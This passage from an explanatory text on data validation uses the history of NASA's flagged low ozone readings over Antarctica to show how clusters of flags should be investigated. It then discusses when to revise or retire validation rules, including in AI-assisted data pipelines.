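A company can see some problems only by looking at many flags together. Suppose a validator normally raises about 20 flags a day on invoice totals. If the flags are independent, the daily count will usually fall between about 11 and 29, so a day with 60 flags needs an explanation. A day with no flags may also need an explanation, because the validator could have stopped running.

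A sudden cluster of flags can mean that the system has a systematic fault or that the world has changed. To tell which, the company can group the flags by supplier, document type, model version and date. If they began with a software update and affect unrelated suppliers, a fault is more likely. If they all come from suppliers of one raw material, its price may have risen. Either way, someone should compare a few flagged values with independent evidence before the company changes the data or widens the bounds.

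### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station was thinning sharply every spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA missed the discovery because its software threw away the low readings. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a Lawrence Hall of Science text for students, for example, describes a computer instructed to "ignore readings that were outside the expected range".

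Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, contradicted the story in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He wrote that the software was designed so that data "are never just thrown out". The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone above a given place) as possible errors. The limit was reasonable at the time because nobody had reliably measured a lower value.

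Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* why the flags still mattered. The software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them, causing what they call a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. NASA kept the measurements, but its software could not produce reliable ozone values from them until the team extended the profiles downwards.

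NASA was about nine months behind in processing data, so it did not reach October 1983 until mid-1984. The team then noticed a sudden rise in flags and first suspected the satellite. But RealClimate (2017), a climate science website, notes that readings outside the polar region were normal, which made a general sensor fault less likely.

The team also compared the readings with the only ground measurements it had, from the South Pole. These showed about 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180. The ground measurements were wrong because the station had used the wrong wavelengths, but they looked normal and came from a trusted source. New measurements from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December, the team submitted a summary of its results for a conference the following August.

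These accounts come from people who had a reputation to defend, but two facts in them are easy to check. The team submitted its summary months before the British paper appeared, and a 1986 paper retracted the South Pole data. The claim that NASA found the low values only after reading the British paper is therefore very probably false.

In 1978, Thomas Kleespies, a programmer for a NASA contractor, found an earlier cluster when he mapped where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure, for ozone below a limit of about 200 units, occurred mostly over the Antarctic. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour and left the matter unresolved. He considers the cluster an early sign of ozone loss, but Bhartia and McPeters write that it was unclear at the time whether such low values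 were real. A log of unresolved clusters, with someone assigned to follow up each one, would at least have made it easier to return to the question.

### When to revise or retire a rule

Silva and colleagues recommend starting with the rule that raises the most flags, estimating the effect of changing it, and then moving to the next. They stop when further changes would save little work or cause too much bias. In the 2004 catering data, two of the 19 rules each flagged more than 37 percent of records, while two others flagged none, so relaxing those last two would save no reviews. A hard rule that never raises a flag may still be worth keeping, since it takes almost no resources to run and may catch a future fault.

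A soft rule can be worth keeping despite a low hit rate, so a better test is to compare the values it flags with the random sample of unflagged ones. If about 1 percent of both groups are wrong and the errors are equally serious, the rule is no better than choosing outputs at random. The company should also count the errors that only this rule catches. If a rule catches 30 errors but other rules catch 28 of them, the company would miss only two errors by removing it.

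Frequent corrections can also be a warning. Oliver and Thompson point out that if an office changes too many answers to one question, the rules may be too strict or the question may be faulty. In an AI system, the faulty question might be a vague prompt or a badly designed form, and fixing it is better than correcting the same field every day. Many very small corrections are another sign that the bounds or the review are too strict.

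Some events, such as a new model, a change in the law or a confirmed exception to a hard rule, call for an immediate review of the rules. After retiring a soft rule, the company can keep running it for a few months without sending its flags to anyone. If more errors then appear in the random samples, the company can check whether the old rule would have caught them.

Policy rules, such as an approval limit, need a different test, because a limit can work as intended even if every payment it stops is accurate. The managers who set the limit should look at how many payments it delayed and how many they refused, and decide whether it is still worth keeping.
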